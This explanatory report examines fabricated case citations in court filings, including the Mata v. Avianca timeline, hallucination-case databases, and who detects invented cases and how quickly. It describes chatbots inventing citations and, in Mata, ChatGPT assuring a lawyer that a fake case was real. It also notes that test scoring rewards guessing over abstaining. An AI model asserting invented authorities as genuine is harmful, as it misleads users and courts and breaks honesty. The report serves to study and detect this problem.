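# Who detects fabricated case citations in court filings, and how late

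## What is a fabricated citation, and who could catch it before a judge relies on it?

A fabricated citation is a reference in a court filing to a judicial decision that does not exist, or one that attaches a case name to the published reference of a different case. The problem became widely known in 2023, soon after lawyers and people without lawyers started using ChatGPT and similar chatbots for legal research. These chatbots run on language models, programs that learn patterns from a huge body of text and use them to generate more. They sometimes state falsehoods as facts, which are usually called hallucinations. By 17 May 2026, Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material, had 1,455 entries.

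The person who drafts a filing, the lawyer who signs it, the opposing lawyers, and the judge's staff can each look up the cited cases and catch an invented one before it does harm. They don't need to know anything about AI, because a citation is meant to give any reader enough information to find the decision.

### The parts of a citation

Earlier decisions often bind an American court and nearly always influence it, so a lawyer who argues that the law favours the client has to cite a case in which a court has held the same. According to Boston College Law Library, citations establish or support the propositions a lawyer argues, and their standard format lets anyone in a law library find the source.

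Dingledy, in *How to Find a Case with the Citation*, explains the parts of a case citation using *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954). The names are those of the parties. "U.S." stands for *United States Reports*, a reporter, or series of volumes, that collects court decisions in order of date. The decision begins on page 483 of volume 347 and dates from 1954. A citation to a lower court's decision also includes the court's name before the year. UHD Library gives an example with a second page number, which points to a specific passage.

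*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) is a fabricated citation. "F.3d" is the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, which prints decisions of the federal appeals courts, and "11th Cir." is the appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. The citation looks genuine, and volume 925 does have a page 1339, but that page is part of *J.D. v. Azar*, a 2019 decision of a different appeals court, as Judge P. Kevin Castel found in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

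Checking whether a cited case exists takes very little time. A reader can look it up by volume, reporter and page on Google Scholar or CourtListener, which are free, or on Westlaw or Lexis, which require a subscription. Some decisions never appear in a printed reporter and have only a database number, such as "2019 WL 4639462" for Westlaw, so they are harder to look up without a subscription. A lookup shows only whether the case exists. Lawyers and chatbots also misquote and misdescribe real cases, so someone has to read the decision to check that the court said what the filing attributes to it.

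### Why a language model can produce one

Citations follow a rigid format, which makes them easy to check but also easy to imitate. A model trained on thousands of citations can learn that a passenger's surname goes before an airline's name, that "F.3d" goes with an appeals court, and that high volume numbers go with recent years. But no pattern links a name like Varghese to a page number like 1339, so the model must have memorized which numbers belong to which case to reproduce them reliably.

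*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains errors like this mathematically. It proves that generating valid statements is in a sense harder than sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. After its initial training on text, a model will generate errors at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate when used to sort statements. The bound has correction terms, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Where facts follow no pattern, as with people's birthdays, a model sorting statements can only guess about facts missing from its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

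Case law fits this account only in part. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already pointed out that the argument concerns facts that tend to appear once. It gives no statistical reason for a model to invent references to publications, which tend to appear more often. Later training probably explains more. Kalai and colleagues observe that developers tune models to do well on tests that award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can't lower the score. A user who demands precedents for a weak argument puts the model in much the same position.

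Newer models do not always invent fewer citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 legal drafting prompts and found that GPT-5.1 invented citations significantly more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) asked 21 models for case authorities from memory. On the tasks that depended most on recall, 20 of the 21 had misleading-answer rates above 94%. A misleading answer names a specific authority that is wrong or a poor match. Statutes seem to be easier. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a November test on Thai law, the 13 proprietary models cited sections from memory and invented almost none. But a national statute book is much smaller than a body of case law, so the result may not carry over to case citations.

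### The checkpoints, from draft to appeal

The drafter of an ordinary written argument in an American civil case is its first reader and the only one who knows where each cited case came from. A drafter who found a case by reading it in a database has already checked it, but one who got it from a chatbot still has to look up the citation and read the decision.

Someone other than the drafter often signs the filing, such as a senior colleague or local counsel, a lawyer admitted in the court's district who signs papers that lawyers from elsewhere have drafted. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a paper to a federal court, lawyer or not, certifies that its legal arguments have support in existing law or in a non-frivolous argument for changing the law. They certify this to the best of their knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under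 the circumstances". Those words do not spell out a duty to look up every case, but Castel read the rule strictly. On his reading, an invented opinion is not existing law, and he treated signing after no inquiry as bad faith, whereas a poor inquiry might have been merely unreasonable. The certification also covers "later advocating" the paper, so a lawyer who learns that a case cannot be found and lets the argument stand may break the rule at that point.

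A judge who finds a violation may impose a sanction, such as a fine, no heavier than needed for deterrence. The signer's law firm ordinarily shares the responsibility. If the other side asks for the sanction, the signer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. A judge who acts without such a request doesn't have to allow that time, but in the circuit that includes New York, the judge must find that the signer acted in subjective bad faith, which is harder to show than carelessness.

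The opposing lawyer is served with the filing and normally has a deadline for answering it. No other reader has a better reason to look up the cases it cites, because a lawyer has to read a precedent to argue that it does not apply, and discovering that it does not exist helps the lawyer's side. The chance of catching a fabricated case also depends on which filing contains it. In federal court, the other side usually files an opposition to a motion, and the party that made the motion then files a reply, which is generally the last word. That party's lawyer can therefore use the reply to expose a fabricated case in the opposition, but the judge and the judge's staff may be the only people who check a case cited in the reply.

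Those readers are the judge, the law clerks who help draft rulings, and other staff, known together as chambers. They have the research databases and can ask another court's clerk whether that court has any record of a case. But they have no client with something to lose, and if the other side has not complained, they may have no reason to be suspicious. A hearing lets the judge ask the lawyer about a case in person, but judges decide many motions without one.

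Once a judge has relied on an invented case in a ruling, it is up to the losing party to spot the mistake and either ask the judge to reconsider or go to a higher court. The higher court's judges and clerks can look up the cited cases themselves, but only if somebody appeals.

### *Mata v. Avianca*, day by day

The first widely known case arose in the federal district court in Manhattan. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls it "patient zero", but Charlotin lists a few lesser-known decisions from the preceding weeks. In one of them, an Australian appeal of 8 May 2023, a self-represented litigant had cited fictitious authorities.

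Roberto Mata alleged that a metal serving cart struck his knee on an Avianca flight in August 2019. The airline asked the court to dismiss his suit, arguing that he had missed the two-year limit for such claims under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers needed legal authority that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that limit. Steven Schwartz, of Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, did the research. The firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT for the first time. He started with a general question, then used prompts such as "show me more cases", and the chatbot, in Castel's words, "complied by making them up".

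Castel's sanctions opinion supplies the dates:

| Date in 2023 | Event | Days since previous step | Days since filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Mata's side files its opposition, with the invented cases | – | 0 |
| 15 March | The airline replies that it cannot find most of the cases | 14 | 14 |
| 11 April | The court orders copies | 27 | 41 |
| 25 April | Mata's side produces invented "opinions" | 14 | 55 |
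| 4 May | The court issues an order to show cause | 9 | 64 |
| 25 May | Schwartz admits that the cases came from ChatGPT | 21 | 85 |
| 8 June | The court holds a hearing | 14 | 99 |
| 22 June | The court imposes the sanction | 14 | 113 |

While drafting, Schwartz had only excerpts of the decisions he was quoting. He later testified that he had searched for the full text of *Varghese* without finding it, but his answer left unclear whether he had searched before the March filing or only before the April one. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed because Schwartz was not admitted in that court. LoDuca read the draft for flow and grammar, looked up none of the cases, and declared under penalty of perjury that the contents were true. A careful reader might have noticed a problem even without a database. In LoDuca's *Affirmation in Opposition* (2023), the descriptions of *Shaboon v. Egyptair* and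 *Peterson v. Iran Air* match almost word for word, except that one names Illinois and the other Washington. The Washington case is also attributed to a court in the District of Columbia.

The airline's lawyers, at the firm Condon & Forsyth, noticed first. Their five-page reply named seven decisions they could not find. Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, quotes the passage on *Varghese*, which they had searched for by name and by citation without finding anything like it. One of the lawyers, Bart Banino, said in CBS News' *A lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare a court filing* that they could tell something was wrong because they recognised none of the cases. The firm specialised in aviation law, according to Above the Law (2023), and lawyers new to the field might well have been slower to suspect anything. Castel's *Order to Show Cause* (2023)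 also credits opposing counsel with raising the matter. The detection delay was 14 days, counted to the first recorded notice, but the lawyers must have noticed somewhat earlier, since they had to write the reply.

Neither LoDuca nor Schwartz withdrew anything. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but assumed the missing cases were unpublished or hard to find. The court ran its own search and could not find several of the cases either. It ordered LoDuca to file copies of eight decisions or have the case dismissed, and added a ninth the next day. LoDuca got an extra week by falsely writing that he was on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away. He then filed text for eight of the nine decisions, six of which were fabricated. Willison noticed that five of the attachments were scanned screenshots of ChatGPT, with a button from its interface still visible.

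The airline's lawyers wrote to the court the following day. Westlaw did not have the two supposed appeals court decisions, *Varghese* and *Miller v. United Airlines*, and their docket numbers belonged to other cases in PACER, the federal courts' public records system. Castel's chambers asked the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit, who confirmed that no party named Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010. Anyone who read *Varghese* could also have told that it was fake, because it opens as a suit over a man's death and then becomes a different man's complaint that an airline refused to board him on an overbooked flight.

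Schwartz made his admission only after Castel ordered LoDuca to show cause why he should not be penalized. Schwartz attached screenshots in which he had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and received the answer that it was. Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith, fined them and their firm $5,000 jointly, and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He said the record would look quite different if they had admitted the truth soon after the airline's reply or the order for copies. By his dates, 99 of the 113 days fell after the airline had named the missing cases. The court was not persuaded by *Varghese* and dismissed Mata's suit as filed too late.

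The invented cases still spread a little further. Counsel defending Schwartz and the firm listed three of them in their own brief's table of authorities, then noticed the mistake and corrected it. When Castel attached the text of *Varghese* to his opinion as a cautionary exhibit, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded it into their databases, with links. According to UNC Law Library, both services replaced the text with an image of it within a few days.

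## What does the public record of cases contain, and what can it not show?

Castel's opinion in *Mata* gives a date for nearly every step, from the filing of the invented cases to the fine. But one case can't show who usually catches fabricated citations, or how soon. Several researchers have collected decisions from many courts, and Charlotin's database is the largest collection. It had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, as Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

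### What gets into a collection

Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis, started the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on hallucinations in court. He relies on referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. He told Robert that his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there.

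A case qualifies if a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds, or at least implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which the court never confirmed that anyone had used AI. Each entry lists the court, the date of the decision, the kind of party at fault, the AI tool, the type of falsehood, the outcome and any monetary penalty. Some entries also briefly describe what happened.

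The database includes cases involving invented quotations, repealed laws and real cases that do not support the argument, as well as fabricated citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the database held 2,203 matters in October 2026, and that in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. Only some of those 933 also contained invented cases, so the total is larger than the number of cases with fabricated citations. It is also much smaller than the number of fabricated citations, since one case can involve dozens. *GenAI hallucinations are still pervasive in legal filings* (Warren, 2025) describes a Virginia school board's dispute in which a self-represented litigant cited 42 authorities that did not exist.

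An entry in the database does not always mean that a court imposed a penalty. Of 50 consecutive entries for decisions dated 4 to 17 November 2025, 21 list no outcome and 11 list only a warning. Nor does an entry always mean that someone admitted using a chatbot. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and found 587 American entries involving lawyers. The database listed the tool as "Implied" in 321 of them and "Unidentified" in another 145. People occasionally cited nonexistent cases before chatbots existed, and *Who Checks the Citations?* gives an example from a 2009 federal case in Puerto Rico. The source of a false citation makes little difference to the question of who noticed it.

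The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025) uses a separate set of 520 cases from ten jurisdictions, decided between January 2023 and September 2025. The researchers searched more than 20 public and commercial databases and counted any case whose official record notes suspected or confirmed use of generative AI in material that a party relied on. This rule is broader than Charlotin's because it does not require the AI to have invented anything, but it is stricter about evidence because it excludes press reports and anecdotes.

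Of the 520 cases, 319 are American, 87 Australian, 57 Canadian and 31 British. The remaining 26 come from New Zealand, India, South Africa, Ireland, Singapore and Hong Kong. These counts depend as much on access to court papers as on the behaviour of lawyers. Researchers can use PACER to read what parties filed in American federal cases, whereas filings in Australia may not be public, and many Australian courts publish only selected decisions.

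The third collection is from Princeton University. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, reports more than 1,000 court filings with hallucinated citations, and growing numbers from both lawyers and self-represented litigants. The total combines the researchers' own finds with Charlotin's data, so it is not an independent check on his total.

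There are national lists too. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes one that an English barrister started after learning of two or three British cases in February 2025. It reached 100 entries in October 2026, with 24 from employment tribunals and 21 from the First-tier Tribunal, which hears disputes such as tax and immigration appeals. Lee includes disputed and merely suspected cases, and warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI or acted dishonestly.

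People without lawyers outnumber lawyers in all of these collections. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025, since updated) gives the split in Charlotin's database for April 2026: 803 self-represented litigants, 509 lawyers and 16 judges. The table shows this split alongside those from the other counts.

| Collection and date | Entries | Self-represented | Lawyers |
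|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's database, April 2026 | 1,345 | 60% | 38% |
| US entries in the same database, October 2026 | 1,492 | 59% | 39% |
| UNSW's ten jurisdictions, to September 2025 | 520 | 68% | 27% |
| British tracker, October 2026 | 100 | 64% | 18% |

The British figure for lawyers is low partly because Lee puts another 18% in a mixed or unclear group and counts lawyers who represent themselves as self-represented. In most entries, there was no filing lawyer, so no lawyer's review could have failed. Conclusions about how lawyers check their own filings can come only from the remaining two fifths or fewer.

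### How fast the count has grown

Willison (2025) found 116 cases from 12 countries in the database in late May 2025, 20 of them from that month. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) estimates the total at 712 at the end of December, with about 90% of the decisions written that year. By October 2026 the total had tripled to 2,203 matters, and Demir attributes 1,264 of them to 2026.

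Other counts rise just as steeply. In the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's set, 5% of the decisions date from 2023, 19% from 2024 and 76% from the first nine months of 2025. Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025) reports a sevenfold increase in 2025. Vaquill counts 4 American entries involving lawyers for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to 12 October.

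Some of this growth must reflect better detection and better collection of cases. Judges who have read about *Mata* know what to look for, and they may now describe in a ruling what they would once have dismissed as carelessness. Courts have also issued guidance on AI, but the UNSW researchers leave open whether that guidance will reduce misuse or lead judges to report more of it.

The quarterly number of cases started to fall in 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, which may be right, but cases not yet added to the database could also account for a good part of it. Subtracting the four quarterly figures from the total of 2,334 leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database had about 712 at the end of December 2025, so roughly 230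 older cases were added later, raising the count by about a third. The third quarter of 2026 would need to grow by only 23% to match the current figure for the first, although the first will presumably grow a little too. The database also dates cases by decision, so a fall in the summer of 2026 reflects documents that people filed weeks or months earlier.

Charlotin does not think hallucinations are a major problem, and told Robert that there are not that many cases "all things considered". The numbers are tiny compared with the courts' caseload. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession cites an estimate of 66 million cases a year in American state courts, and Liu and colleagues put the federal civil cases pending in 2025 at 633,000. But the roughly 1,500 American entries are only the cases in which someone noticed and a court then wrote about it. Nobody knows how many others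 there are, so dividing the entries by those totals does not give a rate of fabrication.

### Pfefferkorn's study of American lawyers

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, is the most detailed analysis of the lawyers in the database. It uses a copy of the database downloaded on 9 October 2025. Keeping only American cases that involved a lawyer, paralegal or federal defender left 117. Removing two cases that concerned self-represented litigants and one duplicate left 114, with court orders dated from June 2023 to 7 October 2025.

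Pfefferkorn read the orders to identify which side had submitted the false material and which firm was responsible. If an order did not include this information, Pfefferkorn checked the docket, the court's list of everything filed in a case. Firm sizes came from the firms' websites and legal directories. Some sizes were guesses, based on the assumption that a lawyer with no website and a firm name like "Law Office of Jane Smith" probably works alone.

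The 114 cases involved 129 firms and government offices, because some cases involved more than one, for example when local counsel filed a brief that another firm had drafted. Of the 129, 65 were lawyers practising alone and 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total. Another 11 firms had more than 25 lawyers, and two of those had more than 1,000. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 64 cases (56%) and the defendant in 35 (31%). The other 15 were matters such as bankruptcies and family disputes, which often have no clear plaintiff and defendant. The AI tool is named in only 34 cases, and 18 of those involved some version of ChatGPT. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one who appeared in four within 30 days.

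Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical case involves a small or solo practice using ChatGPT on the plaintiff's side. That fairly describes the 114 cases, but it does not show that small firms file fabricated citations more often than large ones. That comparison would require knowing how many briefs each kind of firm files and how many of them involve AI, and the study has neither figure. It also does not show that plaintiffs' lawyers do so more often than defendants' lawyers. If plaintiffs' lawyers more often work alone while defendants more often hire firms with research staff, the defense may check plaintiffs' briefs more thoroughly.

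Large firms could also be better at keeping an error out of a ruling. When an opponent calls about a fabricated citation, a firm with several lawyers on the case has someone who can reply the same day, withdraw the brief and offer to pay for the wasted time. No data show how often this happens, but it would make small firms' share of the database larger than their share of fabrications.

The sample also excludes 160 American cases with a self-represented litigant and cases in which an expert witness was at fault. Pfefferkorn included cases in which opposing counsel "and/or" the court had found inaccuracies, but did not count separately which of them noticed the false citations.

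### Is there any tally of who noticed first, or when?

No published study appears to record who first detected the error, or how long detection took, across a large number of cases, though several could have done so. Warren reports a search of the Westlaw database for 30 June to 1 August 2025, which found 22 cases in which "courts or opposing parties" had discovered nonexistent decisions, again counting the two together. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent cases to see what makes the consequences worse. Feldman concludes that the seriousness of the error sets the baseline, and that candour, delay, concealment and blame-shifting often decide how severe the penalty becomes. That review is more about what lawyers do about an error than about who found it.

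The UNSW researchers tried to record when people had used AI in each case, but left those dates out of their report because the record of the proceedings often made them hard to determine. The date of the decision was easy to find, but the researchers warn that it can come well after the AI use.

Charlotin's table has the same limitation, since it gives the date of the decision but has no columns for the filing date or who noticed the fabrication. In *Mata*, the sanctions decision came 99 days after the airline's lawyers reported the missing cases.

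The notes in the database only occasionally indicate who noticed the problem. Of the 50 entries from November 2025, four have a note that bears on this. In *Grimmer v. Citibank*, the bank identified the fabricated citations in its reply. In *Warfield v. W.N. Morehouse Truck Line*, the trucking company complained in a reply about cases that did not exist. According to the notes on *David v. George Chiala Farms* and *Sifuentes v. Christian Brothers Automotive*, the court identified the problem, but the note on *Sifuentes* also records that the citation had previously been flagged in the record. Anyone using the database to count who detected fabrications would probably credit the judge in that case, and might well be wrong.

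Cheong and colleagues call the database's entries "incidents of fabricated citations identified by courts", which can suggest that courts were the first to detect them. The database does not show who was first. Courts confirmed nearly all of the fabrications, in the sense that a judge wrote about them, but an opposing lawyer could have found every one earlier.

To do the tally properly, a researcher would have to open the docket of each case, find the filing with the false citation, and read each later document until somebody mentions it. This is slow but feasible for American federal cases, and much harder where the parties' filings are not public.

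### How selection changes who appears to be the detector

Reading every docket would still give a skewed picture if some detectors' catches lead to written decisions more often than others'. Suppose that in some court system opposing lawyers are the first to catch 100 fabricated citations and judges are the first to catch another 100. Suppose also that 80 of the judges' catches lead to a written order but only 30 of the lawyers' do, because the rest end in a quiet withdrawal or a settlement. A researcher who collects the orders would find 110 cases, and judges made the first catch in 80 of them, or 73%, even though they made only half of all first catches.

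A further distortion arises if some orders leave out the opponent's part. Say that in 10 of the 30 orders, the judge describes only the court's own unsuccessful search for the case. The researcher will then credit judges with 90 catches out of 110. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Invented example | Opposing lawyers | Judges | Judges' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications each group caught first | 100 | 100 | 50% |
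| Catches that led to a written order | 30 | 80 | 73% |
| Catches credited to each group by someone reading only the orders | 20 | 90 | 82% |

The ratio of judges' to opponents' catches among the orders equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of their chances of producing an order. In this example, the true ratio is 1 and the chances are 80% and 30%, so the orders contain about 2.7 judges' catches for each one by an opponent, and judges account for 73% of the total. To correct for this, a researcher would need only the ratio of the two chances, which nobody has measured. Collecting more orders would not help, because judges would still account for 73% of the catches in a database of 10,000 orders with the same two chances.

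The public record probably overstates the share of fabricated citations that judges detect. A judge who finds an invented case is often already writing a ruling and can mention it in a sentence or footnote. An opposing lawyer can phone the other side instead of telling the court. Even an opponent who wants a sanction may never have to tell the court if the signer withdraws the brief within the 21 days allowed by Rule 11.

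But the public record could also understate how often judges detect fabrications. A law clerk who can't find a case may just leave it out of the draft ruling, especially when the argument fails for other reasons, which leaves no trace of the catch. An opponent who has spent hours looking for the case has a motive to complain in writing and ask to be reimbursed for that time. If opponents and judges each made 100 catches, and 60 of the opponents' but only 30 of the judges' led to an order, judges would appear to be the detectors in 33% of cases instead of 50%.

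The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession lists reasons why its own set misses cases, and calls that set likely only the "tip of the iceberg". One of them is that nobody notices the AI use at all, which is a separate problem. The others are routes by which a fabrication can disappear from view after someone has caught it:

- Someone detects and corrects the error early, for example while a judge is actively managing the case, and the final decision does not mention it.
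- Court staff, a judge or an opponent raises it with the party, who resolves it before the hearing.
- The false material makes no difference to the result, so the judge has no need to discuss it.
- The court or tribunal doesn't publish its decision, or publishes it somewhere that researchers can't search.
- The judge removes the matter from the published reasons and handles it in another way, such as an anonymous referral to the lawyers' regulator.

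The last route is becoming common in Australia, according to the UNSW researchers. In October 2025 the South Australian Employment Tribunal announced in a press release that it had referred a practitioner for citing fake cases. The matter did not qualify for the researchers' set because no official case record of it had appeared when they wrote their report.

When fabricated citations are corrected early, the public record probably misses more catches by opponents than by judges, since an opponent usually reads a brief before the judge does. When rulings go unpublished, it misses both equally. Catches by the filing lawyers themselves are the least visible, because a lawyer who finds an invented case before filing deletes it and tells nobody. Their rare appearance in the databases as first detectors is very weak evidence that they rarely catch anything. These gaps can also bias measured delays,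 since a problem that the parties resolve within a week may never reach a ruling.

A better design would start from the filings. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) takes this approach to science, auditing 111 million references in 2.5 million papers whether or not anyone had complained about them. It conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone, and finds that preprint moderators and journals catch only a fraction. For courts, a researcher could draw a random sample of briefs, look up every cited case, and follow each false citation through the docket to see who noticed it, if anyone, and when.

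This would cost more than the scientific audit. PACER charges by the page, and *Who Checks the Citations?* notes that commercial services can bill up to $100 for a query. The free databases have gaps. In that paper's test set, 132 genuine citations had no match on CourtListener, so somebody would have to check each apparent fabrication by hand before counting it. The docket would also leave out phone calls and emails between lawyers, where some of the earliest catches may happen.

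## How do opposing lawyers catch fabricated citations, and why do some miss them?

Opposing lawyers have to read the cases cited in a brief to answer it, so they should discover any invented ones in their ordinary work. Court papers show how some lawyers went from failing to find a case to making a formal complaint, and judges have started asking other lawyers why they never complained.

Invented cases also tend to concern the points that the opponent most needs to answer. Cynthia Feathers, an appellate lawyer, observes in *Beyond the Mirage* (New York State Bar Association, 2026) that what AI invents often favours the person who asked for it. Ignoring a precedent that seems to decide the main dispute for the other side is much riskier than ignoring a routine citation for a rule that both sides accept.

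### From a failed search to a complaint

A failed search alone is weak evidence of fabrication, since the citation may contain a typo or the database may lack the decision. In *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, litigation partner Barago (2026) suggests also checking the case's docket if neither Westlaw nor Lexis has the decision. Barago then recommends listing every suspect citation, ideally in a table.

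Opposing lawyers can be cautious when they first raise the matter. In *Allbaugh v. University of Scranton* (2025), the university said in its brief of 16 June 2025 only that it had been unable to find a Third Circuit decision called *Dreibelbis v. City of Reading*, and that Allbaugh had not supplied a copy, although a local rule required one for unpublished cases. This prompted the court to run its own search, which also found nothing, and it issued an order to show cause nine days after the brief.

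Opposing lawyers can also contact the filing lawyer first. In a New York bankruptcy case, the firm Boies Schiller Flexner told Sullivan & Cromwell about errors in an emergency motion. According to Barago, Sullivan & Cromwell then reviewed its filings and wrote to the court on 18 April 2026, listing the errors and promising a corrected motion.

A private warning can also come after the opponent has done most of the work. In *Support Community v. MPH International*, a federal case in California, the plaintiff's lawyer told the defendant's lawyer about faulty citations in a motion for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide a case without a trial. The defendant tried to withdraw the motion, and the plaintiff objected, presumably because withdrawal would have given the defendant a fresh start. Barago reports that the judge let the defendant refile the motion without the hallucinated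 material, but did not allow new authority or argument in its place. The plaintiff's lawyer also got fees for the extra work the citation errors caused.

If the filing lawyer ignores the warning, as happened in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, the next step is a letter to the judge. A motion for sanctions takes more work, and some lawyers turn to it only when milder measures have failed. In *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners*, an employment case in Arizona, the defendant pointed out fabricated citations in the complaint and in two later filings. The plaintiff's lawyers filed several correction notices, but the defendant moved for sanctions, arguing that the explanations were implausible and the corrections incomplete. In March 2026 the court agreed that sanctions were appropriate.

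### What opponents caught and what came of it

In the Illinois case that Bloomberg Government mentioned for its $59,500 award, a jury returned a $24 million verdict against the Chicago Housing Authority in January 2025, after finding that lead paint in one of its apartments had caused permanent brain damage in two children. The authority's lawyers, at the firm Goldberg Segalla, asked the court to overturn the verdict. Their motion of 17 March cited, for the first time, *Mack v. Anderson*, in which the Illinois Supreme Court had supposedly allowed the kind of evidence that the trial judge had excluded.

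The children's lawyers answered on 20 May, 64 days later. On page 47 of their response they wrote that, as far as they could tell, *Mack* did not exist and somebody had invented it "out of thin-air". A close reader could have become suspicious without a database, because the motion attributed the decision to the state's Supreme Court but cited the reporter for the intermediate appeals court, 441 Ill. App. 3d 819 (3rd Dist. 2021).

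This first catch was far from complete. The motion cited more than 50 cases, and on 17 July its signer still insisted to the judge that only one was a problem. Five days later, the children's lawyers filed a motion for sanctions that listed 14 places where the authority had cited cases for things they do not say. They had also found a second invented case, *First Chicago Bank v. Brandwein*, in a request for more time that the authority had filed on 6 February. Lawyers have little reason to research the precedents in such a routine filing, and the ones who exposed *Mack* took 166 days to report this fabrication.

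In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025), Judge Thomas Cushing of the Circuit Court of Cook County wrote that the fabricated citations would not have come to light without the work of the children's lawyer. He ordered the authority's law firm to pay $49,500 and the partner who signed the motion to pay $10,000, and he struck the two sections of the motion with the worst citations. Striking those sections may have helped the children more than the payments did, because it removed the authority's argument that the damages were excessive.

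In a New York case, a borrower named Jean LeTennier appealed orders in a foreclosure that Deutsche Bank had started in 2018. According to the appeals court (Fisher, 2026, *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v LeTennier*), the borrower's opening brief cited six cases that do not exist. The bank's lawyers identified the six, suggested that AI might have produced them, and moved for sanctions.

The court eventually counted at least 23 fabricated cases in five filings by the borrower's lawyer, who submitted more than half of them after the bank had complained. One, *Tishman Realty & Construction Co. v. Regan*, had supposedly clarified the rule at the centre of the appeal, but the reference leads to an Illinois case with a different name. A review of the borrower's earlier papers also found invented cases in a motion that had been granted. Apparently nobody, including the bank's lawyers, had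 noticed them at the time. In January 2026 the court fined the lawyer $5,000 for the fabrications. According to NYSBA, the lawyer and the borrower also each had to pay $2,500 for pursuing a frivolous appeal.

The opponent's complaint also led to a wider search in a case involving a federal prosecutor. According to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing*, a plaintiff complained that a government brief contained made-up quotations. The prosecutor, Rudy Renfer, said an unfinished draft had been filed by accident. The judge then read other submissions by Renfer and expressed serious concerns about the quotations and the explanation. Finding just one or two false citations can be enough for an opponent to get a judge to check the rest.

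*Jakes v. Youngblood*, a defamation suit in Pennsylvania, is a more ambiguous example. Bishop T.D. Jakes sued Duane Youngblood, a former pastor. Youngblood's lawyer, Tyrone Blackburn, filed a brief on 5 May 2025 asking the court to dismiss the suit. Jakes's lawyers pointed out false material in the brief when they responded on 27 May, 22 days later. The judge's examples were misdescribed rulings and invented quotations, most of them attributed to real cases. Checking only that those cases existed would not have exposed the errors. But Blackburn had also invented quotations from an opinion that the judge, William Stickman, had written in the same suit on 25 April. Stickman and Jakes's lawyers would both have read that opinion recently.

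In *Jakes v. Youngblood* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, it is not clear whether the court or Jakes noticed the fabrications first. Judge Stickman wrote that the court became aware of them while reviewing the briefs and that Jakes "also noticed" them. Jakes's complaint about them had been on the docket for 30 days by the time Stickman wrote this, but someone who read only the order could easily credit the judge with the discovery. Blackburn replied to the complaint by accusing Jakes's lawyers of misquoting cases too. Stickman checked their brief and found nothing fabricated in it, but Blackburn's reply contained more invented quotations.

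A docket can mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting that the opposing lawyer noticed errors first when chambers did. Kearney (2026), in *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, describes a motion to dismiss filed on 4 November 2025 in a trademark suit. Chambers found eight faulty citations in the motion and started drafting an order to show cause, but held the order back to see whether the other side would use false citations too. The other side's response of 18 November contained none and flagged one false quotation in the motion, which was the first recorded notice of a problem.

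### Lawyers who did not notice

The best-known case in which opposing lawyers missed fabricated citations is *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California employment case that the plaintiff appealed after losing on summary judgment. LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) reports that 21 of the 23 quotations in the opening brief were fabricated and that some of the cited cases did not exist. According to the California Court of Appeal's opinion, *Noland v. Land* (2025), the court raised the matter on its own motion before oral argument. The defendants' lawyers had not mentioned the fabrications and appeared to have learned of them only from the court's order to show cause.

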